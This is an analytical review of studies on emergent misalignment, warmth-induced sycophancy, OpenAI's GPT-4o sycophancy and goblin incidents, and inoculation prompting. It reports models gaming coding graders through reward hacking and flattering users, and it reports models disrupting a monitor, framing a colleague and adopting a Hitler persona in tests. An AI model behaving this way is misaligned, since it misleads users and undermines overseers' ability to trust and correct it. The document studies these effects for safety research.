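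Li and colleagues confirmed that the directions from different kinds of bad advice are similar, but found that this does not hold for code. In the open model Olmo-3.1-32B, the direction from medical advice had an average similarity of 0.77 with the one from financial advice and −0.04 with the one from insecure code. In a Qwen model, the direction from medical answers rewritten as code, with their content unchanged, had a similarity of only 0.46 with the original medical direction.

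The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.5 percent of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction cut this to 1.3 percent, but removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3 percent. A safeguard built from one misaligned model could therefore make another more misaligned.

Haseeb and Tahir looked for shared attention heads, rather than shared directions, in three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. One copy learned from harmful medical advice, one from risky financial advice and one from reckless sports advice. For each copy, they ranked 368 heads by how far each one alone moved the original model's activations toward that copy's misalignment direction. Three heads ranked in the top five for all three copies.

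They then replaced the output of each copy's top five heads with what the original model's heads would have produced. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | After replacing the top five heads | After replacing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
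| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The three shared heads were also partly interchangeable between copies. When Haseeb and Tahir moved the heads' outputs from one copy into another, the moved outputs restored on average between 59 and 119 percent of the heads' effect on the second copy's preference for misaligned answers.

These figures come from nine prompts and one small model. All three datasets consist of advice, and the answer pairs that defined the directions all came from the medical copy, which could make the copies look more alike. The experiment supports a shared mechanism for bad advice, but it doesn't show that the mechanism extends to insecure code, where Li and colleagues found a different direction. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. It also reports that an apparently quick recovery from misalignment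 was largely due to a difference in response lengths, so a superficial property of a dataset can be mistaken for a property of the model.

### Distance from the training questions

Li and colleagues reject the persona account. They argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization and is strongest on questions that resemble the training data. To test this, they collected 822 real user prompts that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations on each prompt were from its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, an LLM judge scored the answers for "evilness" from 0 to 100.

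The fine-tuned models gave worse answers to closer prompts. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models. Li and colleagues got the −0.73 figure by averaging scores within groups of up to 20 prompts and using whichever layer gave the best result. Scores for single prompts would be harder to predict. Zhang and colleagues did predict scores for single prompts, also from activations recorded before fine-tuning, and accounted for 20 to 50 percent of the variation in alignment scores.

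For the advice datasets, the correlation may partly reflect how open-ended the prompts are, because open-ended prompts tended to lie closer to the training data and also leave more room for a harmful answer. Li and colleagues found no strong correlation of this kind for insecure code.

Their main evidence against a persona is a comparison with models prompted to be evil. They reason that if fine-tuning simply switched on an evil character, a fine-tuned model should behave like one that plays such a character on request. To prompt the models, they used either an evil system prompt or eight examples of evil answers placed before the question. The table gives the correlation between distance and evilness for models trained on insecure code and for the two kinds of prompting.

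| Model | Fine-tuned | Evil system prompt | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

The fine-tuned models are consistent, unlike the prompted ones, though this difference does not hold in every model. In Olmo, the evil system prompt gave the same correlation as fine-tuning.

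The comparison rules out a character that affects every answer equally, but not the persona features of Wang and colleagues, because fine-tuning could strengthen such a feature most on prompts that resemble the training data. The toy model behaves this way, with a somewhat larger push on medical questions than on others. Wang and colleagues also have a stronger kind of evidence, since they changed a feature and saw the behavior change, whereas distance only predicts the behavior. A direct test would measure whether the toxic persona feature rises less on distant prompts.

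### The Piggyback Hypothesis

Before a model processes a conversation, chat software wraps it in a template, a fixed set of tokens that mark where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. According to the Piggyback Hypothesis, the learned behavior becomes attached to these tokens. During training, they come before every piece of bad medical advice. The same tokens precede the answer to any other question, so a behavior attached to them would appear on every topic.

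If the hypothesis is right and changes at the template tokens carry the behavior, then restraining those changes during training should keep the behavior from spreading. This method is called token-regularized training.

Misalignment is sensitive to tokens with little meaning, as the "flamingo burrito" prompt and several other findings show. Li and colleagues appended one or a few random tokens to Betley and colleagues' eight questions to make 200 variants, and sampled 30 answers to each. Depending on the model, the average evilness score varied by 52 to 74 points between variants. Distance from the training data could not predict these swings, so the resemblance account is incomplete as well. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) also confirms Betley and colleagues' finding that a question's format matters.

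None of these experiments isolates the template, since they changed the system prompt or the user's message. The template is also the same for a question about medicine and one about poetry, so it alone can't explain why misalignment falls as questions get further from the training data. A weaker version of the hypothesis could explain this, because the activations at a template token also depend on the text before it. To test whether the template tokens carry the misalignment, researchers could keep the question fixed, restore the original model's activations at those tokens only, and check whether the misalignment disappears.

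Some tokens in the training answers may also contribute more to misbehavior than others. *TAME* (2026) notes that fine-tuning computes its loss on the response tokens, and tries to identify which of them teach the model to misbehave. This idea is compatible with the Piggyback Hypothesis, since one set of tokens could teach a behavior that another set later triggers.

### Persona-model collapse

The persona account assumes that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays and leaves its set of characters intact. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that the training also damages the model's ability to tell characters apart. They had models play 100 people, such as a tour guide who specializes in Himalayan plants, and rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5. Each model rated every statement 10 times in each role.

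Models trained on insecure code gave cruder answers. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 percent of its ratings before fine-tuning and 73 percent afterward. The models also contradicted themselves more when they repeated ratings, and a measure of the ratings' stability fell by an average of 75 percent across four model families.

Training on secure code had part of the same effect. GPT-4o's share of extreme ratings rose to 48 percent, and stability fell by 60 percent on average. Training two Qwen models on harmful medical, financial and sports advice had a similar but milder effect. Their stability fell by 38 to 47 percent, compared with 26 percent after training on good medical advice.

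A general loss of ability does not explain the excess. None of the four families showed a detectable drop in accuracy on a broad knowledge test. The insecure GPT-4o also answered all 300 questions correctly in a simple lookup task that used the questionnaire's response format.

Costa and Vicente also looked for the damage inside the model. They gave Qwen3-235B descriptions of 1,000 people and counted how many independent directions its activations varied along. A pure shift toward a darker character would move the activations for all 1,000 descriptions together and leave the count unchanged. At the last layer, the count was 10.5 percent lower in the insecure copy than in the original, about 7 percentage points beyond the change in the secure copy. Averaged over all 94 layers, the excess was only about half a percentage point. Each condition had only one training run, so this evidence is suggestive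 at best.

The questionnaires allow a more direct check of the persona account. When the original models played openly toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low. The insecure models, answering as themselves, mostly rated everything high, including care and fairness. They would not have answered this way if they had adopted one of those toxic characters.

Collapse and a shift toward darker characters could still happen together, and Costa and Vicente propose an experiment to separate the two. It would train a model on harmful data while penalizing any change in how the model answers the questionnaire in its various roles. If the model still became hostile, a shift in character would be enough to cause emergent misalignment without collapse.

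## Warmth trained in and warmth prompted in

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested a change that seems harmless, unlike training on insecure code or bad medical advice. They trained five models to sound warmer and measured whether the models stayed factually accurate.

The researchers built their training data from 3,667 ChatGPT answers in 1,617 real conversations that users had shared publicly. They told GPT-4o to rewrite each answer in the voice of a close, supportive friend without changing its meaning or facts, and they checked 50 of the rewrites by hand. They drew equally on six kinds of conversation, including technical questions, requests for advice and refusals, so that the models would not learn to be warm in only one kind of task or forget how to refuse.

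They fine-tuned Llama-8B, Llama-70B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o on the warm answers, and compared each model with its original after two passes through the data. They measured warmth with an automatic score that compares the probability a small language model assigns to a text after phrases such as "My friend said" with the probability it assigns after phrases such as "The stranger said". The score rose in all five models, and human raters also found the fine-tuned models' answers warmer.

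The accuracy test used four question sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as questions about a relative) and Disinfo (conspiracy theories). The researchers used 500 questions from each of the first three and all 125 from Disinfo. GPT-4o judged the answers leniently, accepting an answer if any part of it matched the correct one.

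The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* illustrates the errors with two answers to the question of whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm model proposed to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and claimed that declassified US documents supported the escape story.

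### From 7 points to 30

On plain questions, warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that controls for the model and the question set. Ibrahim and colleagues, however, give an increase of 10 to 30 points in their abstract.

The larger figures come mostly from two of the models and from questions with added text. The researchers added a sentence about the user's feelings, the user's relationship with the model, or how much depended on the answer. In half of the 18 conditions for each model, the user also claimed to believe a wrong answer, for example that the capital of France is London. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, lists the results for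 each condition. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals, in percentage points.

| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User states a false belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 5.2 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| Llama-70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 4.5 | 10.2 |
| Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 13.2 | 27.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
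| Average | 6.8 | 11.3 | 8.6 | 14.7 |

The average for plain questions is 6.8 here rather than 7.43, probably because the table weights the four question sets equally, while the regression weights each answer equally.

The gap reaches 10 points in about a third of the 90 combinations of model and condition, and nearly all of those involve Qwen-32B or Mistral-Small. The largest gap listed for GPT-4o is 8.1 points. "10 to 30" therefore describes the bad cases rather than typical ones. These gaps are averages, and the gap on a single question set can be larger.

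In the regression, the gap grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The table shows that this increase depends on Qwen-32B and the two Llama models. In GPT-4o and Mistral-Small, the gap shrank when the user expressed sadness. When the user expressed admiration for the model, the average gap narrowed to 5.24 points.

When the user states a false belief, warm models' error rate is 11 points higher than the originals'. This is more than the 8.6 in the table because it pools all the conditions with a false belief, including those with a sad or angry user. Warm models also make more errors when the user states no belief. That gap, pooled the same way, is 7.6 points, so only about 3.4 of the 11 points come from increased sycophancy.

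### Is warmth the cause?

Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning had simply made the models less capable, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of math problems. Four of the five warm models scored within three points of their originals on both, which makes a general loss of knowledge or reasoning unlikely. Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU but almost nothing on the plain questions in the main test. The models' refusal rates for harmful requests changed by at most two points, so the training had not broadly undone their safeguards. A developer who ran only these standard tests would have found little wrong with most of the warm models.

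Answer length was another possible cause, since asking for brevity can make answers less reliable. The warm answers averaged 734 characters and the original ones 877. Longer answers contained fewer errors, but only by 0.32 points per 100 characters, so length accounts for about half a point of the gap. Adjusting for length still left a gap of 6.99 points.

Their most informative control was to fine-tune Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o toward a cold style, using the same conversations with answers rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below, depending on the model and condition. This makes it unlikely that the choice of conversations or fine-tuning itself caused the warm models' errors. It is also evidence against the possibility that GPT-4o caused them by introducing mistakes while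 making the answers warmer. The researchers produced the cold answers by removing the warmth from the warm ones, so most such mistakes would have remained.

However, a cold rewrite also changes the style of the answers, so it is not a neutral control. If direct answers improve accuracy, that gain could hide damage from the fine-tuning itself, and the cold Llama-70B did become more accurate than the original. A cleaner comparison would train a model on the same conversations without changing the style of the answers.

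Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, made this comparison with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15,870 conversations from the same public collection. Average scores on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA fell by 6.3 points after training on the unaltered answers and by 5.9 points after training on warm rewrites. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is distribution shift, meaning that the training conversations differ too much from the test tasks.

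That objection is strong for small models but applies less clearly to larger ones. Cold training on the original study's data left Qwen-32B's accuracy almost unchanged, which is hard to explain if the conversations themselves lower accuracy. Shi and colleagues also trained on about ten times as many conversations and used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had the models answer freely. Training Qwen-32B and Llama-70B on the unaltered answers would show how much of their drop in accuracy is due to warmth.

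### The same instructions in a system prompt

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried to make the original Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o warmer with a system prompt instead of fine-tuning. The prompt used essentially the same description of warmth that GPT-4o had followed when it rewrote the training answers. Accuracy fell less than after fine-tuning, and less consistently across models and question sets.

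The earlier version of the study has detailed results for Llama-70B and Qwen-32B. The table gives the change in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points, averaged over the nine conditions with a false belief and the nine without one.

| Model and question | Warm fine-tuning | Warm system prompt | Cold fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B, no stated belief | −5.7 | +2.3 | +5.6 |
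| Llama-70B, false belief | −7.0 | −0.3 | +6.4 |
| Qwen-32B, no stated belief | −10.8 | −3.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen-32B, false belief | −17.2 | −9.5 | −0.4 |

The warm prompt made Llama-70B slightly more accurate when the user stated no belief. Ibrahim and colleagues report that the prompt lowered accuracy by up to 14 points in Qwen-32B and 12 in Llama-70B when the user stated a false belief. Their detailed results, which are averaged over the four question sets, show losses of at most 11.8 and 3.7 points, so the higher figures may come from single question sets.

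Prompting the models to be warm made them no less sycophantic than fine-tuning did. In Qwen-32B, a user's false belief added about 6 points to the loss under either method. In Llama-70B, it added 2.6 points under the prompt and 1.3 after fine-tuning. Prompting had an advantage in these two models because it caused less of the loss that occurs whatever the user believes.

This advantage could exist only because the prompt made the models less warm than fine-tuning did. Ibrahim and colleagues give warmth scores for the fine-tuned models at several stages of training, but none for the prompted ones, so the two methods may not have produced equal warmth. Shi and colleagues found that the amount of warmth can affect accuracy. They gave GPT-4o-mini five prompts, ranging from one that forbade emotional language to the warmth prompt from the original study. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell with each step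 toward more warmth, from 91.5 percent to 89.6, 87.8, 86.1 and 84.6.

A fair comparison would plot errors against warmth for both methods, using prompts of different strengths and checkpoints from different stages of training. It would also need a better measure of warmth. Shi and colleagues tested the automatic warmth score on pairs of answers that people had rated for empathy, and the more empathetic answer scored higher only 31 percent of the time, which is worse than chance. Empathy isn't the same as warmth, but the result is a reason to have people rate the answers instead.

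The prompts also differed in a way that should have favored fine-tuning. The instructions for rewriting the training answers required GPT-4o to preserve facts and technical accuracy, but the system prompt told the model to change only its communication style and did not mention accuracy.

The choice of baseline can even reverse the result. When Shi and colleagues gave Llama-8B the same warmth prompt, its GSM8K score rose from 39.0 to 64.6 percent. They suggest that the long prompt helped the model reason. But their baseline prompt told the model to answer "directly and concisely", which may have kept it from writing out its steps. In the original study, Llama-8B scored 77.1 percent on GSM8K when the researchers asked it to reason step by step.

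### Where the link comes from

A system prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so when warm instructions make Qwen-32B accept more false beliefs, they must be using a connection between warmth and agreement that the model already had.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose two sources for this connection. People often soften the truth or tell white lies to protect a relationship, so warm language and agreement may occur together in the human writing that models learn from. Or developers may have created the connection later, when they trained models on the preferences of human raters who rewarded warmth over correctness. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because the researchers tested only finished assistants. One test would be to have a base model continue warm and cold conversations, and compare how often it agrees with a false claim in each.

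Either way, the connection can be weakened. Shi and colleagues wrote a prompt that asked for warmth on emotional topics and directness on factual ones. It produced the highest TriviaQA score of the eight prompts they tried on GPT-4o-mini, whereas the general warmth prompt lowered the score from 73.2 to 62.0 percent. Sycophancy was harder to remove. Even under the best prompt, GPT-4o-mini chose the answer matching the user's stated view on opinion questions 89 percent of the time.

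They also tried to train models to be warmer without losing accuracy, using 4,803 examples drawn from tasks similar to those in their tests. After training on warm answers to these examples, the three small models lost an average of only 0.6 points on TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. But the models also gained little empathy. On a five-point scale for answers to counseling questions, their scores changed by +0.14, −0.39 and +0.09, compared with +0.81, +0.05 and +0.94 after warm training on the general conversations. The models may have stayed accurate partly because they had hardly become warmer.

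One result from this experiment does suggest that a warm tone used everywhere does some harm of its own. Shi and colleagues trained another copy of each model on the same questions, but with a tone that suited the subject, such as firm when correcting a user and professional for medicine. On a test of whether models stay honest under pressure, the warm copies scored 27, 22 and 55 percent, and the copies with varied tones scored 42, 51 and 62. The evidence is modest, because scores on this test varied erratically elsewhere in the study.

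Most likely, both the training text and the method contribute. Models start with some connection of varying strength between warmth and agreement, and a prompt is enough to bring it out. Fine-tuning can strengthen the effect, and in small models it also causes losses that have little to do with warmth.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into a similar problem in ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people were using. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Two days later, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the effect quickly. The next day, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

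As in the warmth study, the developers had meant to improve the model's manner. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the incident, described changes intended to make the default personality "more intuitive and effective".

The cause was different, however. Ibrahim and colleagues trained their models to imitate warm answers and never rewarded agreement. OpenAI used reinforcement learning and added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this reward could favor agreement directly. OpenAI believes the new reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company called this an early assessment and published no experiment isolating the effect of any one change.

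OpenAI's tests before the release missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, but none of the ones used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company released it because users in a small trial had liked it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the update had trained the model to maximize, so a model could do well in the trial because it was sycophantic.

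## Goblins and reward hacking: traits trained under one prompt

The thumbs-up reward that OpenAI blamed for GPT-4o's sycophancy came from ordinary conversations, so it makes sense that the sycophancy appeared there too. A year later, the company traced a less harmful habit to a reward it had applied only under one system prompt. The habit also appeared without that prompt, so the prompt had not confined what the model learned under it.

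### Creature metaphors

ChatGPT users could choose a personality called "Nerdy", whose system prompt described an enthusiastic, playful mentor. The published part of the prompt calls for playful language but doesn't mention creatures. During reinforcement learning, a reward encouraged answers that fit this personality. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the reward also happened to favor metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures.

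The company first noticed the habit in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check for verbal tics. "Goblin" had become 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers since the launch, and "gremlin" 52 percent more common. This didn't seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase and a second analysis found where the creatures were concentrated. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". Dividing each group's share of mentions by its share of responses gives the rates relative to the average:

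Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

All other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses (26.7 / 0.342). This doesn't show that the reward caused the difference, because a request for playful language might bring out some goblins in any model, and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask it different questions.

To find the cause, OpenAI had its coding agent, Codex, compare answers from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward stood out because it tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2 percent of the datasets audited. OpenAI then tracked how often the model mentioned creatures during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

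Mentions of goblins can grow by the same proportion under the Nerdy prompt and elsewhere but remain far more common under the prompt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rate tripled from 1 to 3 percent under the prompt and from 0.013 to 0.038 percent elsewhere. Goblins would still be about 78 times as common under the prompt. But tripling a small probability raises its log-odds by about the same amount wherever it starts, so training would have pushed the model toward goblins about equally hard in both conditions. On this reading, the prompt did almost nothing to confine the effect of the reward, and the 78-fold gap comes mostly from the prompt itself making goblins more likely.

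Reusing the model's answers as training data probably spread the habit further. The reward had made creature metaphors more common in answers written during training, and some of those answers went into the data for supervised fine-tuning, which taught the model to produce still more. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

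OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside that personality. OpenAI added an instruction to the Codex prompt, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that forbids talk of any animal or creature that isn't clearly relevant to the user's request. It also published a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants the creatures back. The command works because the habit is still in the model's weights.

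The account is convincing about where the habit began, since the audit compared answers to the same tasks, but it is less clear about how the habit spread. OpenAI reports no training run that removed only the reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the spread came directly from the reward and how much from the reused answers.

### Misbehavior that came with reward hacking

In the goblin case, the same habit appeared on more inputs. Rewarding one behavior can also produce other traits that nobody rewarded. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task the developers intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that models that learned to hack coding tasks also became misaligned on unrelated evaluations.

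In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They first gave the model information about the hacks in one of two ways. In one version, the system prompt described the hacks and included a request not to use them. In the other, they trained the model on about 70,000 synthetic documents, such as mock news articles and blog posts, that described three hacks, and then on ordinary examples of following instructions. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks where the hacks could pass the graders. Finally, they averaged the misalignment rates from six tests.

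All four models learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, but only the two Olmo models did after training on documents. The table shows the percentage of the time these models then misbehaved.

| Model and run | Betley and colleagues' questions | Other alignment questions | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 65.0 | 12.8 |
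| Olmo 7B, second | 3.5 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 39.0 | 10.0 |
| Olmo 32B, first | 2.1 | 1.5 | 9.0 | 25.0 | 6.3 |
| Olmo 32B, second | 2.7 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 5.7 |

Judging from the averages, the rates on the other two tests were about zero. One test accounts for five-sixths of the first run's total, so it would be misleading to call that model "12.8 percent misaligned." Golechha and colleagues conclude that the models hacked consistently but that their misalignment was inconsistent. They also trained copies with the hacks disabled. Compared with these copies, the increase in misalignment was significant for Olmo 32B but less clear for Olmo 7B, whose copy had also become slightly more misaligned. For comparison, fine-tuning Olmo 32B on insecure code raised its average by about 4 points.

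The two studies found different effects from training on documents that describe the hacks. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that this training alone did not raise average misalignment, which would mean that the misalignment came from practicing the hacks. In the other study, this training alone raised it in two of the four open models.

*Conditional misalignment* summarizes several ways Anthropic tried to limit the misalignment. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed it from chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests in which the model acts as an agent. Telling the model during training that hacking was allowed worked better. The model still learned to hack, but its misalignment on other tests fell by 75 to 90 percent. Anthropic has begun using this method, called inoculation prompting, to train Claude.

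### Asking for the unwanted trait

Two groups developed inoculation prompting for supervised fine-tuning at about the same time, and gave their papers the same main title after discovering the overlap. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) start with a dataset whose answers show both a wanted trait and an unwanted one. They add a short instruction asking for the unwanted trait to the system prompt of every example, without changing the answers. They fine-tune the model as usual, then leave out the instruction when they test or use the model.

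In the simplest experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 to answer math questions in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training examples had no added instruction, the model learned both habits and carried them over to ordinary chat. When every example included "You always speak in Spanish", the model afterwards almost never spoke Spanish but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model almost never used capitals but still often spoke Spanish. Training on an even mix of Spanish and French answers normally produced a model that spoke Spanish about 60 percent of the time. Adding the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish examples made the model reliably answer in French.

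Tan and colleagues then added the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking, and unpopular tastes in art, music and literature. This greatly reduced the misalignment from all three. Without the instruction, the models still showed the narrow habits they were trained on, such as writing insecure code. The researchers suggest this is because the instruction described malice rather than flawed code.

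The second group, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, also measured whether models learned the useful part of flawed data. They trained Qwen-2-7B on solutions that pass one visible test case by hard-coding its answer. Two of their four inoculating instructions produced a model that solved more problems than the original, even though every training example was a hack. The model presumably picked up correct syntax and the habit of following instructions from the same examples. The method also worked on three other problems:

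- In restaurant reviews, the training data linked any mention of ambiance to a high rating. The best instruction restored most of the accuracy lost to this false clue.
- In a math task, the user was always right during training, which taught the model to agree with users. Most instructions stating that the user was correct reduced this sycophancy, usually at a small cost in accuracy on the trained task.
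- In replies to Reddit posts, the training answers were persuasive and abusive. Four of five instructions reduced the abuse more than a safety instruction added only at test time.

Small changes in wording mattered a lot. In the math task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but "Respond as if..." was much less effective. Tan and colleagues likewise found that mentioning malice worked better than mentioning only evil.

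### Why asking for it helps

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the unwanted answers easier for the model to predict. Training changes a model in proportion to how badly it predicts the answers, so an answer it already predicts well changes it little. The toy model from the section on medical advice can show this if we replace the medical signal with one that is 1 when the training prompt is present and 0 otherwise. The new signal has weight c, and the signal that all questions share still has weight a.

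As before, the numbers are invented, and the unwanted answer starts at log-odds of −3, or 5 percent. An inoculating prompt raises the starting point to +2, and training continues until the log-odds reach +3, or 95 percent. Both signals equal 1 in every training example that contains the prompt, so the optimizer splits the increase in log-odds equally between a and c. When the developer removes the prompt, only a's share remains.

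| Training prompt | Starting log-odds | Total push | Weight c (prompt) | Weight a (shared) | Unwanted answer without the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3 | 6 | none | 6 | 95% |
| Irrelevant sentence | −3 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| Request for the trait | +2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8% |

The request reduces the total push from 6 to 1, and half of what remains becomes tied to the request. An irrelevant sentence has only the second effect, which Riché and Warncke (2026) call conditionalization in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They found that even an arbitrary fixed sentence can keep a learned trait from appearing when that sentence is absent.

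Conditionalization can't be the whole explanation, because an instruction's content affects how well it inoculates. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction saying the assistant's code often has subtle errors reduced emergent misalignment, while a very similar one that didn't mention errors did not. Wichers and colleagues also found that unrelated instructions worked much worse. They measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behavior before training, and in four settings this correlated with how well the instruction worked, with coefficients of 0.57 to 0.90.

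A fifth setting fits the explanation less well. None of the instructions made the original Qwen-2-7B hard-code its answers, so by this account they should have worked little better than an irrelevant sentence, yet they inoculated the model. Wichers and colleagues point out that this model had not yet learned to follow instructions. It may have started to understand the request during training, in which case its behavior before training is an imperfect guide to whether an instruction will work. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) found a related problem in models that do follow instructions: prompts often failed to bring out bad advice or broader misalignment, perhaps because the models refused.

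Conditionalization also affects traits the developer wants to keep. Because the instruction appears in every training example, the model partly ties the wanted trait to it, whatever the instruction describes. Training with the Spanish instruction reduced the use of capitals in GPT-4.1 but not in Qwen2.5-7B. Riché and Warncke report that rephrasing the instruction across examples is an effective countermeasure.

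Inoculation also reduced Qwen-2-7B's ability to follow instructions when Wichers and colleagues applied it to harmless Reddit replies, but not when they applied it to correct code. It made two of the six models they tested more likely to show the unwanted behavior when asked to. Early experiments suggested that inoculation protects less well the longer a model is trained.

### When a similar prompt returns

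In the toy model, the weight c remains after training, so putting the prompt back makes the unwanted answer likely again. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of harmful advice, always with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The resulting models gave misaligned answers 1.2 percent of the time on average without a system prompt, and 48.1 percent of the time with the instruction restored.

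Harmless prompts that trigger misalignment are a bigger concern than prompts that ask for evil, which few developers would use in a product. In *Conditional misalignment*, GPT-4.1 was trained to write insecure code under the same "malicious, evil" instruction. It later gave misaligned answers when the system prompt described it as a maximally truth-seeking AI or a direct, honest assistant. Neither the original model nor a copy trained on secure code did this. Tan and colleagues had seen something similar with a prompt about writing secure code, although their introduction quotes that prompt as "You write insecure code".

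Training on another dataset in *Conditional misalignment* leads GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler when a question uses a certain format. Without inoculation, the model did so 31 percent of the time. The researchers trained ten copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and nine of them adopted the persona much less often or not at all when the instruction was absent. When it was present, those nine adopted the persona close to 100 percent of the time. With the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some copies adopted it as often as 90 percent of the time, while others never did. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters could bring the persona back.

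A different instruction, which mentioned well-known people of the 20th century, suppressed the persona in every copy, and only very similar prompts brought it back. The choice of instruction therefore affects both how well the training works and how many prompts can trigger the persona.

The same study also qualifies Betley and colleagues' earlier finding that models did not become broadly misaligned when users in the training examples asked for vulnerable code for teaching. GPT-4.1 models trained on those examples still gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 7.1 percent of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a similar note about preparing a class. For GPT-4o, the rate with the note was 0.3 percent.

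A prompt's wording doesn't reliably show whether it will act as a trigger. For each test prompt, Kwon and colleagues compared the model's activations just before it answered with its average activations on the training examples. Across prompts, this similarity had a rank correlation with the rate of misaligned answers of 0.89 in the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.77 in a 14-billion-parameter one. Similarity of meaning, as measured by a separate text model, had correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. For a habit of writing in capitals, the activations predicted the behavior equally well, but the text comparison had slightly negative correlations. These results are correlational, and the researchers chose the layer that predicted best, which probably makes the activations look somewhat more predictive than they are.

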